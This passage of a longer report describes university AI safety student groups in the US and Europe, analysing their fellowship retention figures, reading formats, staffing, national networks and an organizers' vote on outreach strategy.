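Students from other campuses could also reach the organizations. In August 2025, organizers from CAIAC, Columbia's AI safety group, went to Constellation for OASIS, a workshop for people who run such groups. The speakers included Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. The Columbia students thanked Kairos for the event. Students at Berkeley, and at Stanford about an hour's drive away, can hear such people without flying across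 the country.

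## Harvard and MIT: the report on the first large term

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published in December 2022, covers the previous three months. Unlike the accounts of Stanford and Berkeley, it reports how many students started a programme and how many were still attending near the end of term. The organizers were open about their mistakes, but they were also recruiting, and used the post to ask for mentors, retreat guests and applicants for jobs at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, now the parent body of both groups.

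### From 15 readers to 130 fellows

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) started in spring 2022. Its founder, Alexander Davies, told The Harvard Crimson that he set it up after he began doing machine learning research and came across arguments that powerful AI systems might be dangerous. By the end of June, when *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) appeared, the group had at least 15 active members. Nearly all were seriously considering careers in AI safety, which was roughly the condition for joining.

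They met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner, and spent about half of each meeting reading in silence. Davies messaged most members before most meetings, especially those he thought might not come.

In the autumn, one weekly meeting of about 15 Harvard and MIT students grew into two organizations. The MIT one is MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), which dates its start to 2022 in *About MAIA*. It isn't clear whether MAIA grew out of AI Safety at MIT, which already existed that spring.

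More than 230 people applied for the two groups' introductory fellowship, and about 130 enrolled. The organizers had meant to spend more of the term on engineering training and research, but changed their plans when they received more strong applications than they expected.

| Programme, autumn 2022 | Took part | Still attending in December |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory fellowship, 13 reading groups | About 130 | About 60 |
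| Governance fellowships, two groups | 15 | 14 |
| Research projects with mentors | 20 | Not stated |
| Reading group on the science of deep learning | About 8 active | Not stated |
| Two retreats | 85 different people | Not applicable |

### How many stayed

Slightly more than half of the 130 introductory fellows had stopped coming, leaving 60 (about 46%). The organizers counted before the term ended, so final attendance may have been lower. If all 13 groups kept meeting separately, the average group had shrunk from ten people to fewer than five.

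The governance fellowships kept 14 of their 15 participants, or 93%, about twice the introductory fellowship's rate. With so few people, one more departure would have cut the figure to 87%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 99%, compared with 38% to 55% for the introductory fellowship, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the calculation assumes that students decide independently whether to stay, and members of a small group don't. One bad facilitator or an awkward meeting time could have led half the participants to leave.

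The two programmes also attracted different people. A Stanford organizer who commented on the report suspected that most of the 15 were already interested in AI governance, and that a smaller share of a larger intake would have stayed. These figures don't show that policy programmes retain students better than technical ones.

Not every departure is a loss, either. One of the organizers replied to another comment that a course on AI attracts people who are excited about AI but don't care much about safety. The organizer saw it as an advantage that AGI Safety Fundamentals, the curriculum the organizers had adapted, spent several weeks on safety before the technical material, so these people could leave early. A retention rate doesn't distinguish them from promising students who got bored.

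### What the organizers credited

The organizers advertised through the mailing lists, course sites and Slack channels of advanced computer science and mathematics classes. They also asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also very important, rather than as a way of doing good.

An organizer who had started a group at the University of Southern California that term similarly thought that members preferred coding assignments and published machine learning papers to conceptual readings about AGI. But many members were still not convinced that AGI threatened humanity this century, and the organizer planned to add back some conceptual discussion.

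The facilitators were another strength, since all but one had done research on their group's topic. The organizers had confirmed most of them over the summer. Few universities have a dozen such people nearby, so experienced facilitators are probably the hardest part for other groups to copy.

Harvard and MIT also had fellows do the readings during meetings. AGI Safety Fundamentals had seven ninety-minute meetings and took roughly 24 hours, including the reading at home. The adapted version had ten two-hour meetings and no homework, 20 hours in total. Fellows spent nearly twice as long in meetings but less time overall, assuming they would otherwise have done all the reading.

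The organizers later cut the course to eight meetings and dropped the final project and the material on governance. They described the new format in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*. A typical meeting alternated between silent reading and discussion, and most readings took no more than 20 minutes. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so facilitators printed extra readings for those who finished early. They also had to cut discussions short to leave time for the next text.

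Davies and Sam Marks, who organized the fellowship, thought that students understood more, had better discussions and had more energy than in a Harvard reading group the previous spring, when participants read at home. This comparison is weak because the participants were different and the programme had grown a lot since then. The organizers sometimes gave different groups different readings, and when a text went badly with groups that met early in the week, they replaced it. They could have compared reading at home with reading in the meeting in the same way, but neither post reports such a test.

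Harvard's fellows rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average rating of how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 out of 10 at the start to 7.4 at the end. The organizers warned that part of the rise was probably due to differences in who answered. About 45% of fellows responded to the first survey and 65% to the last, and about 40% dropped out in between.

The effect could be very large. If the 65% refers to fellows who were still attending, the final average comes from only about 39 of every 100 who started. If nobody changed their mind and these 39 were at 7.4 all along, the other 61 must have averaged about 3 at the start to give the overall 4.7. That is quite believable for people who later dropped out or ignored a survey. The fellowship may well have changed some students' plans, but these averages are also consistent with no change at all. Comparing each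 person's first and last answers would have been much more informative.

The organizers also credited HAIST's office, which opened that term. The group held almost all its meetings there, and members used it for work and weekly socials, where newcomers could meet more experienced people.

More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked nearly full time. That is at least 120 hours a week, three times what Mukobi had allowed for four organizers in his plan for Stanford. The organizers acknowledged that smaller groups could not match this and advised them to get one or two core programmes right before expanding.

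Harvard had all of these things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. MIT used the same curriculum and much the same outreach, and its facilitators also had research experience, but it lost more of its fellows.

### Why MIT lost more students

The December report describes attrition as significantly higher at MIT than at Harvard but gives no separate figures. The 40% dropout rate in the later post allows a rough estimate of MIT's rate. The 40% probably covers only Harvard, because it appears in a footnote to Harvard's survey results and 54% of all fellows at the two universities had already left by December.

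If 40% was Harvard's dropout rate and each university had half of the 130 fellows, then 39 of Harvard's 65 fellows stayed (60%), compared with 21 of MIT's 65 (32%). MIT would have kept about 18% of its fellows if Harvard had two thirds of the total, and about 39% if Harvard had one third. The gap is large in every case, but all of these figures depend on the footnote referring to Harvard alone.

The organizers gave four possible reasons: MIT had no office, its programme started later, fewer groups of friends took part together, and MIT students might dislike reading groups.

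MAIA's meetings moved between classrooms, and the organizers thought this hurt the group substantially. An office makes meetings easier to run and gives fellows a reason to stay afterwards. But HAIST's meetings were well attended in the spring, before it had an office. Its members then were a small group chosen for their interest, so this shows only that committed students will come without an office.

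A late start pushes the last meetings towards exams and final projects. It also gave MIT's fellows fewer weeks to drop out before the organizers' count. If MIT was behind Harvard in the course by December, the true difference in retention was even larger than the count showed.

The explanation about friends would have been the easiest to check. Organizers could have asked fellows whether they had joined with someone they knew, then compared dropout rates within each university between those who had and those who hadn't. They reported no such comparison. Friends can also leave together, so having many friend groups might make a university's retention more variable rather than better.

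The group on the science of deep learning, which met at MIT, is some evidence against a general dislike of reading groups there. The organizers thought it was good for experienced members and produced research ideas. It did less well at attracting newcomers, its original purpose. Reading papers together may have appealed to MIT students who already did research but not to beginners.

Harvard also had the advantage of a core of members who had met weekly since spring. MAIA held no advanced meetings for committed students until late in the term, which the organizers thought had made it harder to form a community. The Stanford commenter asked whether groups of about ten were too large and had raised the dropout rate. Group size might explain losses at both universities, but it would explain the gap between them only if MIT's groups were larger.

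Nobody can separate the causes, because the report covers only one term at two universities and all of these differences were present together. The organizers planned to address all four of their suggested reasons the following term, and to open an office at MIT in February 2023. This was a sensible way to run a good club, but even after a big improvement they would not have known which change had worked.

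### Programmes that came too late

The organizers' other main regret was that they had concentrated on beginners and neglected students who were already committed. The research programme didn't launch until late October, so most of its 20 participants did little research that term. One organizer estimated that there were six to ten projects with one to three students each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer thought the projects were useful mostly for learning skills, and had told students that some probably wouldn't help with alignment. Most full members were too busy to take part.

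This organizer advised the Southern California group, which had no experienced mentors, to teach machine learning engineering instead. Badly supervised projects could frustrate students and put them off the field, and engineering courses were much easier to run well.

Beginners also waited too long for technical material. Many fellows named recent interpretability research as their favourite part, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. Only those who stayed could give this answer, so the students who left might not have liked it. Teaching it earlier would also weaken the filter described above, which relies on people who don't care about safety leaving before the technical part. In MAIA's spring 2026 curriculum, interpretability is still the sixth of eight weekly topics.

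### The two groups since 2022

In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and about 50 other students in its fellowship. The autumn figure of 130 is not directly comparable, because it covered both groups' programmes and spring intakes are usually smaller. By then, members were working on ways to detect unusual behaviour by AI systems and to find which internal components produce a particular behaviour.

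HAIST later became the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The name probably changed around the winter of 2023–24, since Good Ventures' record of a November 2023 grant uses the old name and Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (March 2024) uses the new one. The group's web and email addresses still use the old initials.

Its membership has also broadened. Davies had set out to encourage undergraduates towards technical careers. The *Open House Handout* (2025) from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, describes the group as a community of technical, law and policy students. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* recommends AISST's fellowships among the first steps for law students. An undated AISST membership form puts membership at about 95, across Harvard College and five graduate schools. Applicants generally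 have to complete a fellowship first, and AISST describes its bar for membership as high.

AISST now runs a policy fellowship alongside its technical one. It reports more than 100 applicants and an acceptance rate of about half for each. The policy fellowship would therefore have taken about 50 people, compared with the 15 who started the governance fellowships in 2022. These numbers may be old, because AISST's invitation to apply for spring 2026 still lists autumn 2023 as the most recent round of the technical fellowship.

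Research has become much more prominent than it was in that first autumn. AISST (2024) listed over 24 technical papers and governance works released by members since the start of June that year. Not all of this work came from the club, since some contributors were doctoral students and postdocs who were already trained researchers, and some of the papers were about medical imaging.

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has grown too, but its size is less clear. The group describes its membership as "in the hundreds", and its home page lists more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people on Slack. Applicants for formal membership need to have completed the introductory fellowship or have equivalent experience. People from outside MIT can join if they live in the Boston area. MAIA doesn't define "active", so its 300 can't be compared directly with Harvard's 95.

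Several of the conditions that the organizers blamed in 2022 have changed. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, MAIA has an office that members can use at any hour, and fellows meet there over dinner. The autumn 2026 fellowship began in the week of 28 September, so its eight weeks would have ended just before Thanksgiving. Groups still have about ten fellows, but each now has two facilitators, who are MAIA members with research experience. The reading-group format has lasted four years at MIT, which suggests that enough students there accept it. MAIA gives no retention figures with these details, so it is unclear whether more students now finish.

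The two groups have taken different approaches to online fellowships. In 2022 the organizers didn't know whether reading during meetings would work over video. *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* (2025) explains that participants in AISST's 2025 online programme read for about an hour before an hour-long meeting, while those attending in person still read during meetings. MAIA's virtual summer programme has no work outside meetings and uses smaller groups of about six fellows.

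The two groups still share some work. MAIA sends students interested in policy to AISST's fellowship, and the groups hold a joint weekend workshop every semester. In 2022 the organizers considered their retreats unusually valuable because several participants at each had become significantly more likely to pursue careers in the field. The Stanford commenter thought the retreats sounded more like small conferences and asked whether people might have got to know each other better in a smaller group.

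In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8 (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student, described attending the March 2026 workshop. It included one-to-one conversations and talks by researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The second day lasted until five in the morning, and only one of its speakers was an academic. The student arrived doubtful about predictions that AI would soon automate research, and left taking them more seriously. Several people had questioned whether an academic career would have enough impact, but the student still planned to go to graduate school.

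## Oxford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and national networks in Europe

Oxford had a dedicated AI safety group as early as Harvard did. In spring 2022, about 70 people attended the first talk in the OxAI Safety Hub's series on AI alignment. About 60 were taking AGI Safety Fundamentals with the hub, which kept accepting applications during the course.

The hub also organized summer research projects, with AI safety researchers in Oxford as mentors. These projects didn't compete with classes, unlike the ones that started late at Harvard and MIT that autumn. No published account gives the number of projects that students finished.

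Full-time staff who had already graduated helped run the hub. EA Cambridge also had such staff, and paid graduates have since become common in the larger European groups.

### Oxford's group leaves the AI society

By 2024 Oxford had a Safety and Governance team within OxAI, a general AI student society. The team probably continued the hub's work, but the relationship between the two is unclear. In summer 2024 the team left OxAI to form the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI).

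OAISI says in its *About Us* that it exists partly because Oxford's AI safety community would benefit from an organization specifically for research and education in the subject. In an earlier version, it added that this was particularly true for undergraduates. Its other reason is that many people in Oxford could do good work on AI safety but either haven't come across it or aren't working on it.

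The second is a reason to recruit students, which the team could have done without leaving OxAI. The first comes closer to explaining why the team left, but it doesn't identify anything that the society prevented the team from doing. Stanford's organizers had needed to get away from the EA label, but the Oxford team didn't, because its parent society already had AI in its name. The team may have wanted to set its own priorities, since OAISI focuses mainly on catastrophic risks and a general AI society has to cater for members with many other interests.

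In late 2025 OAISI was running three regular activities. On Mondays, researchers discussed new technical work over dinner. On Thursdays, students could spend four hours working on projects in the computer science department, with pizza and a list of ideas for those who needed one. The third activity was a reading group, already full, on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to evade their overseers.

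These activities mostly suit people who know something about the field. OAISI has introductory programmes that require no technical background, and it also recommends BlueDot Impact's courses to beginners. It suggests that people who know the basics apply to research programmes such as MARS, which the Cambridge group runs.

### Cambridge: from a worldwide course to a local hub

EA Cambridge ran a worldwide course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, before the city had much for local beginners. Most participants and facilitators in the summer 2021 round lived outside Britain. The organizers' nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026, according to its *About us* page.

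The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) began in September 2022. In its first year it ran introductory reading groups based on the same curriculum, supervised group research projects and two machine learning bootcamps, according to *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time...* (Erlebach, 2023). One bootcamp lasted two weeks in March and April 2023. It accepted applicants from abroad and assumed familiarity with Python and some linear algebra, but no machine learning experience, according to *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (hannah, 2023).

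Hannah Erlebach ran the Cambridge AI Safety Hub alone, full time, until summer 2023, and then advertised for one or more successors. By early 2025 the hub had the equivalent of two full-time staff and wanted a third, according to its *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*. Harrison, in *What I love about AI safety fieldbuilding at Cambridge*, put the salary at roughly £45,000 to £56,000. Meridian Impact, a community interest company (a British legal form for social enterprises), was the employer and also provided the office.

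Harrison, one of the co-directors, had moved from Canada and, unlike a student who organizes a club between lectures, considered the work a career alternative to technical research or software engineering. Harrison particularly valued being able to run whatever programme seemed most useful, with almost no constraints.

CAISH's programmes vary in how closely they are tied to the university:

- The Fast Track, a six-week programme in early 2025, accepted students, academics and working professionals. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* offered to help with train fares from London.
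- MARS pairs students with experienced researchers, according to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's entry in the students' union directory.
- *Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA)* describes paid posts for Cambridge students only. Fewer than ten students would work eight hours a week for a term with AI safety professionals in the city.
- The policy fellowship was a six-week reading group, with cohorts of five to eight meeting in the Meridian office, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH Hiring*.

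The Fast Track differed from the usual introductory fellowship. Participants first attended between one and three workshops on the basic arguments and completed assignments. Those whose work was satisfactory could then choose from more advanced workshops, some involving programming and others on policy, and had to attend at least four to complete the programme. After the introductory workshops, a programmer and a civil servant might therefore attend few of the same sessions. A drawback was that the hub needed enough specialists to teach all the options.

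Cambridge has a high concentration of AI safety researchers, especially in David Krueger's university lab, according to Erlebach. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Membership Application* lists Krueger, Neel Nanda of DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, among the guests at members' meetings. Members also get priority for desks in the office. By July 2025, more than 100 researchers, technologists and founders were using the building, some of them working on biosecurity and other related problems (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025).

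Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub operating costs* describes the hub (CAISH) as a network of students and professionals, which makes it hard to compare with a club such as Stanford's. Professionals can mentor students and show them what a job in the field involves, but they also take places on the programmes. Without separate figures for students and professionals, the hub's size is a poor guide to how many Cambridge students it reaches.

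### Imperial's group for postgraduates

The weekly paper discussion at Imperial College London's EA club was unusual for its time because it mainly attracted master's and doctoral students.

In February 2022, 11 members went on a research retreat to work on entries for a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Stanford's EA club also spent a weekend on that year. The group also hosted seminars by speakers from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. Francis Rhys Ward, a doctoral student who directed the group, gave a lecture on long-term risks from AI in the university's AI ethics module.

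Postgraduates already had the technical background to start with recent papers, unlike the newcomers for whom Richard Ngo had written his curriculum in Cambridge. Imperial later had an introductory AI Safety Fundamentals reading group as well, and course notes from it are on Thomas Walker's website.

A lecture in an existing module also reached students who would never have joined a club. But it needed a group member senior enough to teach, and few undergraduate groups have one.

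### Zurich and Lausanne

The group at ETH Zurich began as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA). From 2022 it also organized talks, social events and courses, according to Zurich AI Safety's 2026 advertisement for a director. The reading group's exact starting date and founders are not public. ZAIA was not on the spring 2022 list of active groups, perhaps because it was doing too little to qualify or because the organizer who made the list hadn't heard of it.

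The Zürich AI Alignment Group was made up of students, researchers and professionals, according to its profile. They offered AGI Safety Fundamentals every semester, discussed recent papers in a seminar and collaborated on research. Students did much of the recruiting. The listing for *AI Safety Intro Evening* shows that 53 people went to the ninety-minute event in ETH's main building, where students introduced the problem of AI safety and a six-week version of the course.

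The group now calls itself Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) and has grown well beyond the university. Its AI Futures talks drew up to 40 new people per session in 2025. On 27 September that year, ZAIS held the first Zurich AI Safety Day, which received more than 350 applications and had over 200 participants. More than 20 organizations sent representatives, including Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. A few months later, when ZAIS advertised for its first paid director, its team consisted of seven volunteers.

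The director would advise students at ETH and the University of Zurich, and experienced staff at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft. ZAIS wanted someone with enough professional standing to do both, which would rule out most recent graduates. It had funding for 14 months from May 2026. It could consider only citizens of Switzerland, the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries, or people with a Swiss work permit, whereas Cambridge could sponsor visas.

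EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, has a smaller group that has remained part of the effective altruism movement. It seems to have started as Lausanne AI Alignment, which Open Philanthropy described as a student group when funding its ten-day bootcamp on machine learning and alignment. Lausanne AI Alignment also hosted a 48-hour hackathon in which participants looked for failures that occur only when several AI systems interact. Its *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL* advertised possible co-authorship of a large research report for students with strong entries.

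Safe AI Lausanne, as the group is now called, is a commission of EA Lausanne, an association at EPFL and the University of Lausanne. It has the separate name that many American organizers wanted, but it is not a separate organization. It could still attract prominent speakers. *AI Horizons*, its announcement of a March 2024 panel, lists two EPFL professors, one of them the president of the Swiss Science Council.

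Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group* (2026) also announced meetings every two weeks from March, open to anyone. Sixteen people signed up for a four-week course at the same time, according to the *AI Safety Fellowship* listing. Each session included a free dinner and began with 40 minutes of reading, followed by a discussion, much like the fellowships at Harvard and MIT.

Effective Altruism Switzerland connects the ETH and EPFL groups. It has two full-time organizers, supports EA groups in Zurich and Lausanne, and provides career advice for ZAIS. There is no public record of the ETH and EPFL groups running a course together or sharing organizers.

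In 2025, when it was still looking for money to hire a director, Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) planned to support new student groups throughout Switzerland and eventually become a national organization. It also hoped to influence the global AI summit due in Geneva in 2027. Swiss AI Safety Days (2026), the successor to the Zurich AI Safety Day, announced an event at ETH for 7 and 8 November 2026, with a target of more than 300 participants.

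### One Dutch foundation for several cities

In the Netherlands, a student group has become a national organization. Safe AI Netherlands' *Over ons* ("About us") traces its history to the AI Safety Initiative Groningen, which students started in 2023 to teach AI safety. In 2024 the group admitted professionals, ran several rounds of its course and organized hackathons with Apart Research, a nonprofit. In 2025 its members published papers at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and it began pairing new researchers with doctoral-level supervisors.

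In 2026 Alexander Müller and four co-founders created Safe AI Netherlands, a foundation with chapters in Groningen, Amsterdam and Utrecht. A small national team sets strategy and provides shared infrastructure, including a standard course. Each chapter has its own director and organizes local courses, events and community. The foundation has also advertised paid positions on starting teams for Eindhoven, Delft and The Hague.

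A founder in a new city would therefore have a course, a project programme and advisers from the start. The advisers include researchers and officials from Dutch ministries, whom a new student club would struggle to recruit. The foundation says its role is to teach beginners and support their first real contribution. After that, it mostly provides introductions and letters of recommendation.

More than 100 people have completed its course in over nine cohorts, and about 60 now complete it each year. It wants to raise that to at least 250 a year by mid-2027, mainly by teaching the same course in more cities. Adding cities is unlikely to be enough by itself. If the 60 come from all three chapters, each chapter averages about 20 a year. Six chapters at that rate would reach 120, so each would also have to roughly double its numbers to meet the target.

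Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Communities*, a 2026 version of the AISafety.com directory, lists active groups in some of the new cities, including Delft and Eindhoven. It isn't clear whether the foundation's teams would join these groups, replace them or compete with them for the same students. Amsterdam also had its own group, AI Safety Amsterdam, which offered technical and governance courses based on BlueDot's curriculum and had a small research group of master's students working on interpretability.

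The national structure also makes groups harder to count, since Safe AI Netherlands could be counted as one organization or three groups. Ana Paula Castillo Rodriguez is both its national head of growth and the director of its Amsterdam chapter, so the foundation would have to fill two posts if she left.

Others had tried to create national or city organizations by finding a director first. AIS Netherlands and AIS Brussels each sought a founding executive director before securing any funding. The Brussels group hoped to work with mid-career professionals and on EU policy. Parts of the two job advertisements are nearly identical to the one ZAIS published in 2025. The Zurich advertisement even offers connections in the "German policy ecosystem", presumably left over from a version for Germany. This suggests that organizers in several countries shared a plan, or at least a template. Germany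 now has a national body too, Safe AI Germany.

### Shared courses across borders

AI Safety Hungary, another national organization, offers courses, events, hackathons and individual mentoring to students and professionals. It advertises its courses on social media, and its mailing list grew from about 140 contacts in October 2023 to about 530. It considered replacing BlueDot's introductory curriculum with one from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, but decided against it. It also helped start a group in Dublin and planned to support an international course throughout 2025.

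The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) was its partner in Dublin. ENAIS connects researchers and organizers in different countries, but its main project is the international course AI Safety Collab. When ENAIS advertised for a part-time executive director, it said that thousands of people had taken part.

AI Safety Collab (2025) offered local groups an eight-week course from August, followed by an optional four weeks of project work. Groups could choose a technical or governance curriculum. The organizers supplied templates, trained facilitators, held coordination calls and offered help with advertising, while local groups looked after their own participants. In earlier rounds, 63% of participants completed the course.

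This goes further than AGI Safety Fundamentals did in 2022. At that time, EA groups could help a founder recruit past participants as online facilitators, but the founder still had to publicize the course, collect applications and arrange the cohorts. Sharing this work is particularly useful in a city with few interested students. Kairos provides money and mentoring rather than shared organizing, so a European group could benefit from both kinds of support.

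### How Europe differs from the United States

The clearest difference between Europe and the US is the prominence of city hubs in Europe. Zurich's group recruits from two universities and several large companies, and Cambridge's runs programmes for people who travel from London. Open Philanthropy funded a coworking space in Zurich for researchers and other professionals. In the Boston area, by contrast, Harvard and MIT students kept separate clubs even after both came under the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

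But both sides have exceptions. OAISI mainly recruits Oxford students, which makes it closer to an American campus group. MIT's club accepts members from across the Boston area, and Berkeley has Constellation's shared office, though the student group is separate from it. A few large hubs may also make Europe's groups look more professional than they are, since smaller ones, such as those at Durham and Tilburg, have published much less about how they work.

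The use of paid graduates is another difference of degree between the British and American groups. According to its committee list, OAISI has a programme manager, Juliana Eberschlag, who previously studied philosophy in Canada. The Cambridge group has had full-time staff since its first year. Several organizers at Harvard and MIT were already working nearly full time in autumn 2022, so American groups that grew large needed a similar amount of labour.

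Shorter degrees could plausibly explain some of the European hiring of staff, though none of the groups gives this as a reason. A bachelor's degree usually takes three years in England, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and four in the United States. An English student who joins a group in the first year and helps run it in the second has only the final year left, when exams matter most. Many British master's courses last just a year, which is barely long enough to finish a fellowship and then lead one.

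Paid posts do not necessarily last longer than a student's time as an organizer. Erlebach left within a year of CAISH's founding. The hub's 2025 contract for a programme manager was for six to twelve months, with renewal intended, and Zurich had money for only 14 months. An undergraduate who starts organizing in the second year of a three-year degree might stay longer.

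## What organizers agree on: retrospectives and a vote

By 2024, enough groups had run for a year or more that their organizers could compare their experiences. The organizers' guide of October 2024 collects opinions from 13 groups on 27 points of strategy and is the closest thing the groups have to a shared handbook.

Its compilers began in June 2024 with an online meeting of 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities, who discussed what the groups were for and how they could learn from one another. The organizers considered writing a guide together but worried that people would pick up each other's opinions. So the compilers asked organizers at 11 universities to write their own accounts of about two pages, on topics such as structure, advertising and events that had flopped, and received seven. They drew up 21 claims from these accounts, and about 15 organizers voted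 on the claims at the OASIS 3.0 workshop in August. The organizers then discussed eight of the claims, mainly the controversial ones.

Asking for separate accounts was a good precaution. The vote shows how widely other organizers shared the opinions of seven groups, but it wasn't an independent check, because the claims came from the groups' accounts, which some of the voters had probably written.

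### The votes

| Claim | For | Against | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the readings in the session | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Accept fewer than about half of applicants to the introductory fellowship | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Mention catastrophic risk explicitly in advertising | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Be as truthful as possible in outreach, even if it sounds "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Research projects are generally a good activity after the introduction | 7 | 5 | 6 |
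| Include hands-on work, such as coding, even in introductory fellowships | 2.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 | All |
| Start newcomers on something shorter than a fellowship | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Avoid changing the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum too much | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |

The compilers don't explain the half votes, which presumably came from people who were undecided. No claim with a recorded count drew more than 12.5 votes, so a few people abstained on each of those claims. Everyone agreed that groups should hold frequent socials, work with any general AI club on campus and be selective about membership.

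These are small numbers. If organizers in general were evenly divided, a random sample of 11 would still split 9 to 2 or more unevenly about 7% of the time, and a 7 to 5 split would be common. The voters also weren't a random sample, since they had chosen to attend a workshop and people whose groups had already collapsed were unlikely to be there.

Even a unanimous vote by organizers would not prove that a method works. Their agreement is reasonable evidence about things they can see for themselves, such as whether students have done the reading or which mailing list brought in the applicants. They are much less able to judge which programmes lead to careers in AI safety, because the results come years later and many of the students would have found the field anyway.

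Groups don't always follow the agreed advice. Organizers agreed that participants should do the readings during the session, as they had at Harvard and MIT in 2022, and nobody asked to discuss the point. Yet the compilers found that a large share of groups, perhaps most, still set the readings as homework.

The guide's headings alone could also mislead readers about several votes. One describes hands-on content as beneficial in introductory programmes, especially technical ones, but organizers voted 7 to 2.5 against the claim that such programmes should include it. Another recommends selecting primarily for talent, which organizers rejected 9 to 3. A third describes long machine learning bootcamps as unsuitable for university groups, but the vote leaned slightly the other way, 5 to 3.5. The compilers marked all three "uncertain", which seems to mean that organizers disputed the claim rather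 than tentatively accepted it.

### Naming catastrophic risk in publicity

Advice on how to publicize a group changed within two years. In 2022, the organizer who had counted 16 active groups wrote a widely read guide to starting one, which suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to appear more mainstream. That spring, Georgia Tech's EA club had advertised its reading group as a way to learn about cutting-edge research in deep learning and interpretability, in the context of making AI safe and beneficial. It also promised everyone who filled in a one-minute form a free copy of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI, so students would soon learn about the danger even though the first email did not discuss it.

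The Harvard and MIT organizers likewise led with how technically interesting the problem is. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, they recommended that other groups do the same and described rewording their messages for different audiences. Gabriel Mukobi was less cautious, and mentioned human extinction in his emails to Stanford students that September.

By August 2024 the vote was 9 to 0.5 in favour of mentioning catastrophic risk explicitly. Organizers left the wording flexible, and the compilers gave "existential risks", "global catastrophic risks" and "risks from advanced AI" as examples. The last is vague enough that a student who saw it on a poster could expect a discussion of biased hiring software. The same organizers voted 8 to 3.5 against being as truthful as possible if that included sounding "doomy", their word for pessimism about humanity's chances. Most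 of them wanted groups to mention catastrophic risk, but not necessarily to show how worried the organizers were.

The compilers don't say why the advice changed, but it was probably because the subject had become less strange after ChatGPT. In 2023 many prominent researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A club that mentioned extinction on a poster could now point to well-known scientists who had also warned of it. Student groups helped collect professors' signatures, according to *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025), recommendations that one organizer compiled from conversations at the next OASIS workshop.

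Vagueness is also a problem because it attracts people who want a different club. The members of Lucy and Josh's group in Vancouver mostly cared more about present-day harms. Lucy and Josh advise founders who care most about catastrophe to start small and establish that focus in the group's culture before expanding. However, their group had said from the start that it emphasized catastrophic and existential risk. Its trouble came from also welcoming every other concern, and clearer advertising might not have prevented that.

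A case on the other side comes from an organizer at the University of Buenos Aires, who described presenting the group at first as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society, and letting the readings introduce the heavier topics gradually. One of the regulars, a physics professor, might have ignored an invitation that began with extinction, since she had come to learn about reducing bias in her research and discovered that the subject was much larger than she expected.

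The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative has since moved further from the 2022 approach. After the 2025–26 academic year, its organizers were revising their curriculum to spend more time on strategy and the reasons for concern, and less on technical problems and papers. They also wanted speakers to make the case for AI safety, because audiences had struggled to follow talks about individual papers.

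### The career-club model

In late 2022, a former head of marketing for Columbia's EA club argued that the groups were offering students the wrong thing. The club's attractive poster, which invited people to scan a code and talk about AI, brought in applicants but not talented machine learning students. The organizer thought those students would rather build their careers than sit around having philosophical discussions.

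The proposed model was Machine Learning at Berkeley, a student club with no particular focus on safety. Its roughly 50 members spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects, and it admitted around 7% of applicants. Neither members nor organizers were paid. Members joined because projects often turned into published papers and because they wanted to work with other ambitious people. The proposal was for AI safety groups to keep their discussions but recruit mainly through projects and engineering courses, teaching the arguments about risk along the way. It applied mainly to students suited to experimental research, since discussion might still be the right focus for more conceptual work.

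The University of Southern California's group was already trying something similar, and it attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first term. But its organizer had told the Harvard and MIT team that many of these students were still not convinced AI threatened humanity this century.

An Oxford organizer thought the main danger was that a club offering research experience to new members would attract and train people who cared only about making AI more capable. Many machine learning students want that experience, so Oxford used a round of AGI Safety Fundamentals as a filter before its research projects. The Columbia organizer conceded the point and suggested a preliminary training programme of papers and coding assignments, so that organizers could judge how much each student cared about safety. This would work only if ambitious students didn't learn to say what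 the organizers wanted to hear.

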